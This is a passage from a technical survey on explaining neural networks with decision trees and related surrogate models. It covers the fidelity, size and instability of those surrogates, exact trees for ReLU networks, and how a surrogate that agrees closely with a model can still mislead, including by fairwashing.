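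$$\sum_i \Big[\sum_{z \in N_i} \psi(x_i, z)\big(f(z) - \theta_i \cdot z\big)^2 + \alpha_i \lVert\theta_i\rVert_1\Big] + \beta \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\lVert\theta_i - \theta_j\rVert_2$$

The first term keeps each explanation close to the black box on altered copies *z* of example *x<sub>i</sub>*, giving the most weight *ψ* to the nearest copies. The second keeps the number of attributes in each explanation small. The third penalises differences between explanations, and the analyst can raise *w<sub>ij</sub>* for pairs of examples that should have similar explanations. When *β* is zero, every example keeps its own explanation. As *β* rises, explanations merge until a single explanation covers the whole data set.

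MAME's tree resembles the one that Zhang and colleagues built from filter weights, but MAME doesn't use the network's internals. Its tree also has no tests at the branches. A new input receives the explanation of the nearest training example, and the reader has to work out what the members of a group have in common.

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues tested whether an explanation predicts how much the output changes when an input moves from a baseline, such as all zeros, to its actual values. Across five networks, MAME's average squared error was 34% lower than that of a method that selects representative LIME explanations, and 8% lower than that of clustering finished LIME explanations. MAME's errors can still be large. For a network that predicts cars' fuel economy, its squared error was 491. If the outputs were in miles per gallon, the typical error was about 22, roughly the average fuel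 economy of the cars in the data. Each figure averages over every level of the tree, so it doesn't show how faithful the few groups near the top are.

The user study is more encouraging for MAME. Thirty data scientists, ten for each method, saw four explanations of a random forest that predicts loan repayment, each covering a group of applications. They then assigned ten applications to these groups and guessed the forest's predicted probabilities. With MAME, they chose the right group for an average of 7.5 applications, and their guesses were typically about 18 percentage points off. With the representative LIME explanations, they chose the right group for 2.9, barely better than chance, and their guesses were about 33 points off. None of the participants saw an ordinary decision tree, so the study doesn't show whether MAME would have beaten one.

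### Slanted tests and logic gates

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, kept simple leaves and made the tests more powerful. At node *i*, an input **x** takes the right-hand branch with probability

$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{w}_i + b_i)\big)$$

Here **w**<sub>*i*</sub> is a list of learned weights, *b<sub>i</sub>* is a learned constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. A larger *β* moves that probability closer to 0 or 1. If the weighted sum is 2 and *β* is 1, the input goes right with probability 0.88. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching its leaf. The tree outputs the fixed class probabilities of the most likely leaf.

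A single node in Frosst and Hinton's tree can represent a slanted boundary, which an ordinary tree would need many tests to approximate. They also trained it differently, fixing the depth in advance and adjusting all the nodes together, so the early cuts could still change. The training targets mixed the true labels with the network's predictions.

Frosst and Hinton tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. A soft tree of depth eight classified 94.45% of test images correctly when it learned from the true labels alone, and 96.76% when it also learned from a network that classified 99.21% correctly. Learning from the network therefore closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the network. They do not report how often the tree and the network agreed, but the two accuracies imply agreement on between 96.0% and 97.6% of test images. On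 a data set of letters described by numerical attributes, the tree was right on 81.0% of examples and the networks it learned from on 95.9%, which implies a much wider range for agreement, between 77% and 85%.

The tree is hard to read because each test involves every pixel. A complete tree of depth eight has 255 internal nodes, and an MNIST image has 784 pixels, which makes about 200,000 weights. An explanation of one prediction still involves eight sets of 784 weights. People can view each set as a picture, and some of the pictures make sense. In a smaller tree, one node near the bottom separates 3s from 8s, and its weights highlight the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. Nodes near the top separate many digits at once, so their pictures are harder to describe. Attributes with no spatial layout, like those in the letter data, don't form a picture. Frosst and Hinton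 could have raised accuracy slightly by averaging over all the leaves, but every explanation would then have involved every node.

Researchers have since trained other readable models to learn from neural networks. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) used networks of logic gates. A logic network converts numbers to yes-no values with learned thresholds and passes these through layers of gates, each of which combines two inputs with an operator such as "and" or "or". It then counts the active gates assigned to each class. In the bank example, one gate might be active when income is above 30 and debt is at most 10. An "exactly one" gate could represent the network that approves people with either a home or a guarantor, but not both.

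The training minimises

$$\alpha T^2\, \mathrm{KL}(p^{t} \,\Vert\, p^{s}) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}$$

The first term measures the gap between the class probabilities of the teacher, *p<sup>t</sup>*, and the student, *p<sup>s</sup>*, after the temperature *T* has evened them out. The second term, the cross-entropy, penalises predictions that differ from the true labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Suh and Jha use a teacher because logic networks are hard to train from labels alone, as the error signal fades as it passes back through the layers. Across 20 tasks with tabular data, using a teacher improved accuracy by up to 15%, and some students were more accurate than their teachers.

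As with the soft tree, this result is evidence of a better classifier but not of fidelity to the teacher. A logic network may also be harder to follow than a tree. Each gate is simple, but a decision depends on a count of many gates, most of which take their inputs from earlier gates.

### Where the figures can't be compared

The table sets these surrogates beside an ordinary extracted tree and TreeView.

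| Surrogate | What it divides | What is in each region | Uses the network's internals? | How researchers measured fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted tree (Bastani and colleagues) | Input space | One label or number | No | Matching outputs, F<sub>1</sub> or squared error |
| TreeView (Thiagarajan and colleagues) | Hidden activations | One label | Yes | Not measured, only accuracy |
| Additive curves (Tan and colleagues) | Nothing | The same curves for all inputs | No | RMSE against the network's scores |
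| Model-based tree (Herbinger and colleagues) | Input space | A linear equation | No | R² against other kinds of black box |
| GLEAMS (Visani and colleagues) | Input space | A linear equation | No | R² during fitting; rank correlation in tests |
| MAME (Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues) | Training examples | A short linear equation | No | Error in predicted changes from a baseline |
| Soft tree (Frosst and Hinton) | Input space, with slanted cuts | Fixed class probabilities | No | Not measured, only accuracy |
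| Logic network (Suh and Jha) | Input space, through thresholds and gates | Counts of active gates | No | Not measured, only accuracy |

The last column doesn't support an overall ranking. The R² of 0.99 for a model-based tree comes from a simulated formula with three attributes, and the RMSE of 0.92 for additive curves comes from real bike rentals with 12. Neither is comparable with 96.76% accuracy on digits. Only Tan and colleagues fitted trees, curves and linear models to the same networks, but their figures for trees measure accuracy. Sizes are just as hard to compare, because a leaf with an equation takes longer to read than a leaf with a label, and nobody has established how many leaves take as long to read as one curve.

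An analyst can still make the comparison for a particular network. The bank could fit additive curves with and without pairs, and a tree small enough to read, then test all three against the network on the same new applications. If adding pairs hardly improves the fit, the curves alone are probably the better summary. If it improves the fit a lot, the network relies on interactions, and the bank can check whether the effects of the strongest pairs change abruptly, which suits a tree, or gradually, which suits a grid.

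## Can a tree match a network exactly, and how large would it be?

If a network's hidden units all use ReLU, some tree matches it exactly. The network divides its input space into regions and applies one simple formula in each, so the tree can list the regions and their formulas. But there are usually far too many regions for a person to read. Anyone who wants a readable tree has to merge regions, accept errors or change the network.

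### A network that is already a tree

This network has one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 1)$$

The first unit is on when *x* is above 0, and the second when *x* is above 1.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* ≤ 0 | off | off | 0 |
| 0 < *x* ≤ 1 | on | off | *x* |
| *x* > 1 | on | on | *x* − 2(*x* − 1) = 2 − *x* |

Each row describes an activation cell, a region of the input space in which the same units are on. Inside a cell, every unit either passes its sum through unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to an affine formula, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The fourth combination, with only unit 2 on, never occurs, because a number above 1 is also above 0. Two tests therefore give an exact tree:

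```
x ≤ 0:        output 0
x > 0:
    x ≤ 1:    output x
    x > 1:    output 2 − x
```

The tree agrees with the network at every *x*, so its fidelity is perfect on any test set, even one unlike the training data.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network (one without loops) has an exactly equivalent tree with a linear formula in each leaf. When the input has several attributes, the boundary where a unit switches on is usually slanted, so the tree needs slanted tests like those in Frosst and Hinton's soft tree.

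*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that builds such a tree for a classifier. The algorithm works through the hidden units from the first layer onwards. It splits a node along a unit's boundary only if some of the inputs that reach the node switch the unit on and others leave it off. Once the state of every unit is settled, the class scores are affine functions of the input, and the algorithm adds tests that compare them until one class has the highest score throughout each leaf.

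The resulting tree can be larger than necessary. Suppose the network above approves an input whenever *f*(*x*) is positive, which happens when *x* is between 0 and 2. The algorithm would cut at 0, 1 and 2 and produce four leaves, but the middle two would both have the label "approve". A tree without the cut at 1 would give the same answers. Chang and colleagues' small example of the algorithm has the same redundancy, with three leaves where two would be enough.

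### How the number of cells grows

When a network has two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches on along a straight line. The first line cuts the plane into two regions. The second can add two more, the third can add three, and so on, so ten units can create up to 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 cells. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) derives this count for lines in a plane. For *n* units and *d* inputs, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives the maximum as

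$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}$$

Each added layer can multiply the number of cells. A second layer of ten units can divide each of the 56 cells into at most 56 pieces, for a limit of 3,136, and a third such layer raises the limit to 175,616. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows why the true maximum is lower. If only one first-layer unit is on in a cell, the second layer receives a single varying number from that cell, and ten units can divide its range into at most 11 pieces. If every first-layer unit is off, the second layer receives only zeros and cannot divide the cell.

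The number of cells grows much faster when there are more inputs. A layer of 128 ReLU units on 19 attributes, the size of the first hidden layer in the TreeView demonstration, can have up to about 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> cells. The demonstration's data set has only 2,310 patches, so nearly all of those cells would be empty.

These are maximums, and a particular network may have far fewer cells. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes separate research on how many cells to expect, given a network's initial weights and how they change during training. But counting only the occupied cells may still leave a large tree. *REALM* points out that a trained network can produce a nearly unique on-off pattern for each example, in which case an exact tree would need about one leaf per example.

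Chang and colleagues describe their trees as growing only polynomially with the width of the hidden layers, which is true when the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed. But the exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. Doubling the width therefore multiplies their bound on tree size by 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, for a network with four inputs and two hidden layers, and by 2<sup>57</sup> for one with 19 inputs and three hidden layers.

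They built the trees for software to check rather than for people to read. Their networks were small controllers with two or four inputs, and each conversion took less than a minute. Verifying whether a controller reaches its goal was up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network for a task with two inputs, and up to twice as fast for a task with four. An exact tree suits this purpose because a proof about the tree is also a proof about the network.

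A network can be much smaller than its tree because many branches share the same weights. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, show that *M* units can represent a tree with slanted tests and 2<sup>*M*</sup> leaves, so 30 units could represent a tree with about a billion leaves.

Even a single path through an exact tree can be hard to read. If the TreeView demonstration's network used ReLU throughout, a path in its exact tree could contain a test for each of the network's 256 hidden units. Each test would weigh up to 19 attributes, so explaining one decision could involve 4,864 weights.

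### The price of testing one attribute at a time

Tests on single attributes are easier to read, but even a simple slanted boundary takes many of them. Take the network that approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt, with both attributes rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and applicants spread evenly over the resulting square. The boundary is the square's diagonal.

One way to build the tree is to divide the income axis into *m* equal strips and cut each strip once, at the debt where the diagonal crosses its middle. The tree is wrong in two small triangles per strip, one on each side of the crossing. Both triangles have two sides of length 1/(2*m*), so each has an area of 1/(8*m*²). The total error over all *m* strips is

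$$m \times 2 \times \frac{1}{8m^2} = \frac{1}{4m}$$

The tree has 2*m* leaves and a fidelity of 1 − 1/(4*m*).

| Strips | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 95% |
| 25 | 50 | 99% |
| 250 | 500 | 99.9% |

Halving the error doubles the number of leaves, so 99% fidelity takes 50 leaves in this construction.

The tree needs more leaves to reach the same fidelity when the comparison involves more attributes. Suppose the network approves couples whose average income exceeds their debt, and all three attributes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The same approach divides the two incomes into an *m*-by-*m* grid and cuts each square of the grid once on debt. This gives 2*m*² leaves and a fidelity of 1 − 1/(6*m*), so 99% fidelity now takes 578 leaves, even though the rule still fits in one sentence.

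### Merging cells into regimes

*REALM* (September 2026) replaces the exact cells with a few dozen larger regions, which it calls regimes. It first trains a second network, the student, to imitate the original. The student has only one hidden layer, so it has far fewer cells than a deep network could have. On tabular data, the original had hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, and the student had one of 256. The student's training gives 70% of the weight to matching the original's outputs and 30% to matching the true labels.

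The method then records which of the student's hidden units are on for each example and clusters these on-off patterns into *K* regimes. The clustering gives a mismatch more weight if the unit is on for that example. Inputs in the same cell have identical patterns, so they always fall in the same regime. Two earlier methods, MLM and SEE-Net, cluster the continuous activations instead, so they can separate such inputs.

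Finally, the method fits a linear model in each regime and trains a separate model, called the gate, to predict an input's regime from its attributes. A prediction is a weighted average of the linear models' outputs, but on tabular data one model usually gets nearly all the weight. For the bank, the gate's coefficients might show that a high income favours regime 3, and regime 3's linear model would show how debt affects the decision there.

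Cells with similar patterns don't necessarily have similar formulas. In the network *f*(*x*) above, the patterns (on, off) and (on, on) differ in only one unit, but the output rises in the first cell and falls in the second, so one straight line would fit the two together very badly. The clustering ignores how strongly each unit affects the output, so it doesn't distinguish mergers that cause large errors from those that are harmless.

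The results on three tabular data sets show what the merging costs.

| | Bike rentals (RMSE) | California house prices (RMSE) | Forest cover type (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 89.5 | 0.515 | 0.995 |
| Student network | 90.4 | 0.525 | 0.991 |
| REALM | 142.3 | 0.608 | 0.963 |
| One linear model | 203.5 | 0.830 | 0.937 |
| Number of regimes | 50 | 150 | 30 |
| Gate AUC | 0.988 | 0.738 | 1.000 |

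(Lower is better for RMSE, and higher for AUC.)

The student is almost as accurate as the original, so most of the loss comes from replacing its cells with regimes. REALM still recovers about 45% to 70% of the accuracy that a single linear model loses. It also beat MLM and SEE-Net's final interpretable model on all three data sets.

These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity. The researchers fitted the linear models to the true labels, but in small regimes they also used some invented examples labelled by the original network. They don't report how closely REALM's predictions match the network's. On the bike data, the two errors imply only that the RMSE between REALM and the original network is between about 53 and 232 rentals.

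One of their experiments also suggests that the network's own regions may matter less than the design implies. In a variant, the gate assigns inputs to regimes itself, and the linear models are refitted to match. On house prices, the gate had recovered the original regimes poorly (AUC 0.738), yet the variant predicted slightly better than the standard version, so a different division of the inputs evidently worked just as well.

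The number of regimes involves a trade-off. More regimes allow a closer fit, but each has fewer examples, and small changes to an input are more likely to move it to another regime. The researchers analyse this in an idealised setting where each regime gives an input a score and the highest score wins. Their stability guarantee is informative only if the winner's lead exceeds a threshold proportional to

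$$\sqrt{2\ln(K-1)}$$

All else equal, going from 10 regimes to 150 raises the required lead by about half. In the experiments, the error on bike rentals was lowest with 10 regimes and rose after that, while results for house prices and forest cover kept improving up to 200. The experiments measured accuracy as *K* changed, but not how often inputs switched regimes, so the evidence for the effect on switching is mainly theoretical.

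REALM's explanations are also long. On house prices, the linear model for the largest regime used all eight attributes. If the others did too, there would be 1,200 coefficients, not counting the gate's. The regimes are easier to understand on images, where they separated handwritten digits by style and dogs by pose, but the linear models there use learned image features that have no names.

### When does a shallow tree exist?

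Some boundaries, but not all, need ever larger trees as the data get harder. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) that every yes-no classifier falls into one of three cases. The theorem covers any family of tests that is not too rich in a technical sense, including thresholds on single attributes and slanted cuts in a fixed number of dimensions.

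Their example is a disc in the plane, with "yes" inside and "no" outside. If the tests can only use the horizontal position, no tree classifies all data correctly, because a point inside the disc can lie directly below one outside it. This is the first case, in which some error always remains.

The disc falls under the second case if the tests can use any straight line. A tree can then get as close to the disc as anyone likes, but the depth it needs depends on where the data lie. When all the points lie near the edge of the disc, the tree needs many short sides to follow the curve, and no fixed depth is enough for every such data set.

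Suppose no data ever fall in a thin ring just outside the disc. A polygon can then surround the disc with all its sides inside the ring, and a tree that tests those sides one at a time makes no mistakes. If the ring is one-twentieth as wide as the disc's radius, 11 sides are enough. This is the third case, in which one depth suffices for every level of accuracy and every distribution of the data that leaves the ring empty.

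Bressan and colleagues show that if a classifier has a limit on tree depth that depends only on the accuracy target, and not on the data, then it also has a constant limit. The trees for such a classifier therefore don't have to keep getting deeper, even slowly, as the target rises.

The proof starts from trees of some depth *d* that do slightly better than guessing on every distribution. It then shows that a majority vote among a fixed number *r* of these trees can reach any accuracy. Stacking the trees, so that each leaf of one leads to the top of the next, turns the vote into a single tree of depth at most *rd*. The constant *rd* can be very large. If *d* were 3 and the vote needed 100 trees, the combined tree could be 300 levels deep.

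If each test uses one attribute, the income-and-debt boundary belongs to the second case, and a tree of any fixed size does little better than guessing when every applicant's income is almost equal to their debt. With slanted tests, the boundary belongs to the third case, and one test is enough.

If slanted tests are allowed, every ReLU classifier also belongs to the third case, because its exact tree has a finite depth. Being in the third case therefore doesn't guarantee a readable tree. The theorem also doesn't give a way to find the tree, and Bressan and colleagues explicitly leave aside how much computation that would take.

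A large tree can also represent a very simple rule. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) proves that no tree of polynomial size can decide whether two points in a network of links are at most two steps apart, although a short program can do it quickly. Similarly, a tree that decides whether two people have a friend in common by checking ten possible friends one at a time has 2,047 leaves, and each further candidate roughly doubles that number. The size comes from the tree format, which has to repeat the remaining checks on separate branches.

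### Finding a tree inside the network

Even when a network computes a small tree, an analyst may struggle to find it. Boix-Adserà (2024) notes in *Towards a theory of model distillation* that finding the tree is NP-hard for someone who can only query the network. TREPAN and similar algorithms avoid this difficulty by growing trees greedily, but they may miss the small tree as a result.

Boix-Adserà shows that looking inside the network can make the problem tractable. The result applies to yes-no attributes and assumes that each path from the top of the tree corresponds to some weighted sum of the network's activations, with weights that are not too large. For the path "income above 30 and debt at most 10", the sum must equal 1 for applicants who meet both conditions and 0 for everyone else.

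The algorithm tests candidate paths by trying to fit such a weighted sum. This lets it discard combinations of conditions that the network doesn't represent, instead of searching through all of them, and build a tree from the rest. If all combinations of attribute values are equally likely, the running time is polynomial in the size of the tree, the number of attributes and the other quantities involved. For arbitrary distributions, the running time also depends on 2<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* is the tree's depth. That factor is 16 at depth 4 and 32,768 at depth 15.

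A further theorem concerns data instead of computing time. If a class of networks can be converted into trees as accurately as desired, the number of example inputs needed is proportional to

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the tolerated share of disagreements and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. Surprisingly, this does not depend on the size of the network or the tree. The analyst has the network's weights, so the examples only have to show which inputs are common. But the theorem doesn't say how to do the conversion quickly.

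The main assumption is hard to satisfy. Boix-Adserà cites many studies in which networks represent meaningful features as weighted sums of activations, and successfully extracted trees from networks trained to learn small trees. But there may be no small tree that matches a network trained on loans or photographs, and Boix-Adserà acknowledges that networks often learn functions that no small tree can express.

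### Changing the network to suit the tree

An engineer who is still training the network has another option, which is to steer it towards behaviour that a small tree can describe. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, argue that extracting a simple tree afterwards is "somewhat ill-posed", because nothing in ordinary training encourages a network to be simple. Their method, tree regularisation, minimises

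$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}\big(y_n, f(x_n;\theta)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

The first term measures the errors of the network *f*, with weights *θ*, against the true labels. To calculate the second, the algorithm grows a tree that imitates the network and finds Ω, the average number of tests an input passes through. In the loan tree, 94 of the 200 applications went through one test and 106 went through two, so the average is 1.53. A larger λ pushes the network to be simpler.

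Training uses gradients to adjust weights, but growing a tree involves discrete choices and has no gradient. The researchers therefore train a small second network to estimate Ω from the first network's weights, and they update this second network as training proceeds.

A single small tree may be too restrictive for the whole input space. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) allows a separate tree for each of several regions chosen in advance, such as patients with different levels of illness. Penalising the sum of the path lengths tended to oversimplify the easy regions and leave others complicated, so the method mainly penalises the regions with the longest paths.

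On artificial data, the regional method reached 93% accuracy with an average of 8.2 tests per input. A network without the penalty reached 83%, and its trees needed an average of 17.9 tests. The researchers had designed these data with five distinct regions and noisy labels, which favours the method. The method also achieved good accuracy with short paths on real data. A doctor who reviewed the HIV trees preferred one from the regional method to a tree grown directly on the data, because the regional tree's tests captured more genetic information about the virus.

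Across six real data sets, the trees agreed with their networks on 87.6% to 91.0% of examples. Wu and colleagues want the network to depart from the tree on difficult cases where a more complex rule is more accurate, so they don't aim for 100% agreement. A stronger penalty would raise fidelity but lower accuracy. Allowing these departures is reasonable for prediction, but the tree may be least reliable as an explanation on the difficult cases, which most need explaining.

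It is unclear how much the penalty improved fidelity, because there are no fidelity figures for trees grown from the unpenalised networks. TREPAN's trees agreed with ordinary networks on 86% to 96% of examples, but on different tasks. On four of the six data sets, the regions were unnamed k-means clusters rather than categories chosen by experts.

The result is a new network, as with Zhang and colleagues' retrained image networks, and it may be as accurate as the old one but make different decisions. A bank that has not yet chosen a network could sensibly prefer one that a small tree describes well. But if the old network has already refused an applicant, a tree that describes the new network doesn't explain that refusal.

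## Can a tree with high fidelity still mislead?

A tree can agree with a network on almost every input and still give a false picture of it. The few disagreements may fall on the cases that matter most, or the tree may test attributes that the network ignores. A very different tree may match the network equally well. A reader may also mistake an accurate description of the network for an accurate description of the world.

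### When the exceptions matter most

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use models that people can read rather than black boxes with separate explanations. One objection to such explanations is that a surrogate that agrees with the black box on 90% of inputs is wrong about the other 10%. Rudin argues that if people can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can't trust any of them, or the black box itself.

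This argument is weaker when the network's outputs are available, because the bank can withhold the explanation whenever the tree and the network disagree. Doing so removes the errors that fidelity measures, although the tree's reason may still be wrong when the two agree.

The argument is much stronger against using a tree to show that a whole network is sound. Suppose the bank's network wrongly refuses everyone who has changed jobs in the past month, and these people make up 1% of applicants. A tree that leaves out this fault loses at most one percentage point of fidelity. With only 15 tests available, an algorithm will probably use them where they raise fidelity more, so a tree with 98% fidelity could easily omit the fault.

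Defenders of approximate explanations reply that a simplification can be useful without being exact. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares surrogates to the idealised models that scientists use, and argues that surrogates remain valuable if people know where they differ from the original. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists used an AI system to help detect lung lesions in X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced it. With the highlights, they were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

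In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), however, people failed to identify defective models from feature attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions instead. Hatherley and colleagues also concede that such explanations can't reliably reveal when a model relies on a spurious correlation.

None of these experiments used trees. The best evidence for trees is Bastani and colleagues' cancer example, in which small trees revealed that a forest was using the time to recurrence as an input. That fault affected a large share of predictions, so even a crude tree could reveal it. An engineer who finds a suspicious branch can check it by running the network on suitable inputs. But finding no suspicious branches is weak evidence that the network has no faults, especially rare ones.

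### The same answers for different reasons

Rudin considers a surrogate's use of different attributes from the original model a more important problem than its errors. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race to imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history.

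An explanation can have perfect fidelity even though the black box uses a prohibited attribute and the explanation doesn't. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* using two attributes that always have the same value, so a test on one gives the same answer as a test on the other.

Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone born abroad and approves everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 were born abroad, and most of those 200 live in one district of the city.

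| | Live in the district | Live elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 190 | 10 |
| Born in the country | 10 | 790 |

The network refuses the applicants in the top row. A tree that tests only whether an applicant lives in the district refuses those in the left-hand column. The network and the tree disagree on 20 applicants, so the tree's fidelity is 98% and its kappa is 0.94. Neither figure shows that the tree tests the wrong attribute. If the two attributes matched perfectly, fidelity would be 100%.

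An auditor could expose the difference by changing every applicant's recorded birthplace but not their district. The network would reverse all 1,000 decisions and the tree would reverse none, so agreement would fall from 98% to 2%. For this check, the auditor only needs to be able to run the network. Measures of internal fidelity, which compare what the two models base their decisions on, could also detect the substitution.

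Invented inputs help here too, because TREPAN draws each attribute separately, which breaks the link between birthplace and district. A tree that tests the district would then match the network on only 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of inputs, while one that tests birthplace would match it on all of them. Independent sampling can waste tests on applicants who don't exist, but it also separates attributes that are too closely linked to tell apart in real data. This only works if the algorithm can test birthplace, so an auditor should check that the tree had access to every attribute the network receives.

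### Explanations that make a model look fair

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) introduced that term for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' chances of a positive prediction. A random forest that predicted whether people had high incomes had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. They found a short list of rules that agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people but had a gap of 5.8 points. (A rule list is equivalent to a tree with a single long branch.) For a forest that predicted reoffending with a gap of 17 points between racial groups, they found a rule list with a gap of 8 points, but its fidelity was only 74.8%, which should make an auditor suspicious.

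A larger study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found higher fidelity. It looked for surrogates at most half as unfair as the black box, using several definitions of unfairness. With logistic regression as the surrogate, fidelity stayed above 92% for income, 96% for a bank's marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit default. The credit result is less impressive because those black boxes had unfairness gaps of only one to four points. The reoffending models had gaps of 14 to 31 points, and halving those reduced fidelity the most.

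The surrogates did about as well on people whose data had not been used to fit them, so testing on new data would not expose most of them. Some also had high fidelity to other black boxes trained on the same task. The researchers conclude that fidelity alone is a misleading measure of an explanation's quality.

Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the gap between two groups' average outputs differs between a surrogate and the black box by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, where an error is the surrogate's output minus the black box's. Suppose a network approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and a tree approves 55% and 45%. The average errors are −5 points for men and +5 for women, so the gap shrinks from 20 points in the network to 10 in the tree. The tree could halve the gap this way while disagreeing with the network on only 5% of applicants. This can happen by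 accident if the tree's mistakes favour one group.

An auditor who can run the network and knows which group each applicant belongs to can avoid the problem by calculating the gap from the network's outputs. The danger is greatest for people who see only the surrogate. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating the range of gaps among all surrogates with a given fidelity. If the range is wide, the fairness of one surrogate is only weak evidence that the network is fair.

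Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how such explanations affect trust. They built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. They then showed 41 law students either the model or one of three explanations of it. The explanations agreed with the model on 97.3% to 98.9% of test cases.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model enough to deploy it |
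|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation that included race, gender and relevant criminal history | 10% |
| An explanation that included none of these | 70% |
| An explanation that included the criminal history but not race or gender | 88% |

Criminal history here means previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, which the students had rated as the most relevant attributes. Each group had only about ten people, but the differences are too large to dismiss. Trust depended on which attributes the explanation showed, not on its fidelity, even though the students had been told that the explanations were only correlational. In a further test, six people could explore several explanations, including ones organised by race and gender, and only one of the six people trusted the model.

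The value of a surrogate therefore depends partly on who supplies it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that explanations of single decisions are useful for debugging and scientific discovery, where everyone shares a goal, but of very limited use when the company and the person affected have opposing interests. Similarly, an engineer has good reason to look for a tree's errors, but a company using the tree to defend a refusal may prefer not to find them.

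### One of many possible trees

Even if the analyst is honest, the tree may depend heavily on chance. When two cuts are almost equally good, small differences between samples determine which one a greedy algorithm makes.

Suppose a cut on income has a true gain of 0.090 and a cut on debt has a true gain of 0.085. If each estimate has an independent random error of about 0.01, the algorithm will choose the debt cut about 36% of the time. With 100 times as many inputs, the errors shrink to about 0.001, and the algorithm chooses the debt cut about once in 5,000 runs. The top cut also determines which inputs reach the cuts below it, so a small change there can produce a very different tree with almost the same fidelity. Bastani and colleagues found that about a third of the nodes differed between runs even with 20,000 samples per cut.

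In *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models*, whose final version appeared in 2025, Lu and Lee prove that a cut settles down as the number of invented inputs grows. The theorem assumes that there is a single best cut, that the inputs are drawn uniformly and that the algorithm is greedy. It covers categories as well as numbers, and the usual measures of impurity. For an attribute that runs from *a* to *b*, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the best threshold is

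$$\hat{s} \pm \frac{3(b-a)}{2(n-1)}$$

Here *ŝ* is the threshold found with *n* inputs. If incomes run from 0 to 100, 1,001 invented applicants give an interval of ±0.15.

That interval is too narrow for many networks. It worked well when Lu and Lee tested it on a function that jumps at a single threshold. But suppose the network's score equals income. The best single cut is at 50, and the cut that ordinary tree software finds moves with the average income in the sample, whose error shrinks only with the square root of *n*. With 1,001 applicants, the threshold would typically be off by about 0.9, six times the width the formula allows on either side. The cut still converges to 50, but the analyst needs many more inputs.

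Lu and Lee reduce the effect of chance by repeating the search for each important test about 100 times on fresh inputs and taking the most common result. They do this only for the few tests that people will read, because doing it for a whole large tree would take too long. In a simulation with two attributes and nine such tests, the repeated searches chose the same attribute 100% of the time for eight tests and 97% of the time for the other.

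Lu and Lee consider exact ties rare and harmless, since either cut works equally well. This is reasonable for predicting the network's output, but not for finding out what the network uses. If birthplace and district always match in the real data, a test on either one splits the data identically, and choosing district would hide the discrimination by birthplace. Uniform sampling breaks the tie, but the tree then also describes regions where no data fall. In one of their own trees, for house prices in Boston, two branches contained none of the 506 real observations.

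Whether chance matters also depends on how people use the tree. *Approximation Trees* points out that if the tree replaces the black box, the path it follows is a legitimate explanation of each prediction, even if chance partly determined the tree's structure. If the black box still makes the predictions, an analyst should extract several trees and be wary of any test that appears in only some of them.

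### The network is not the world

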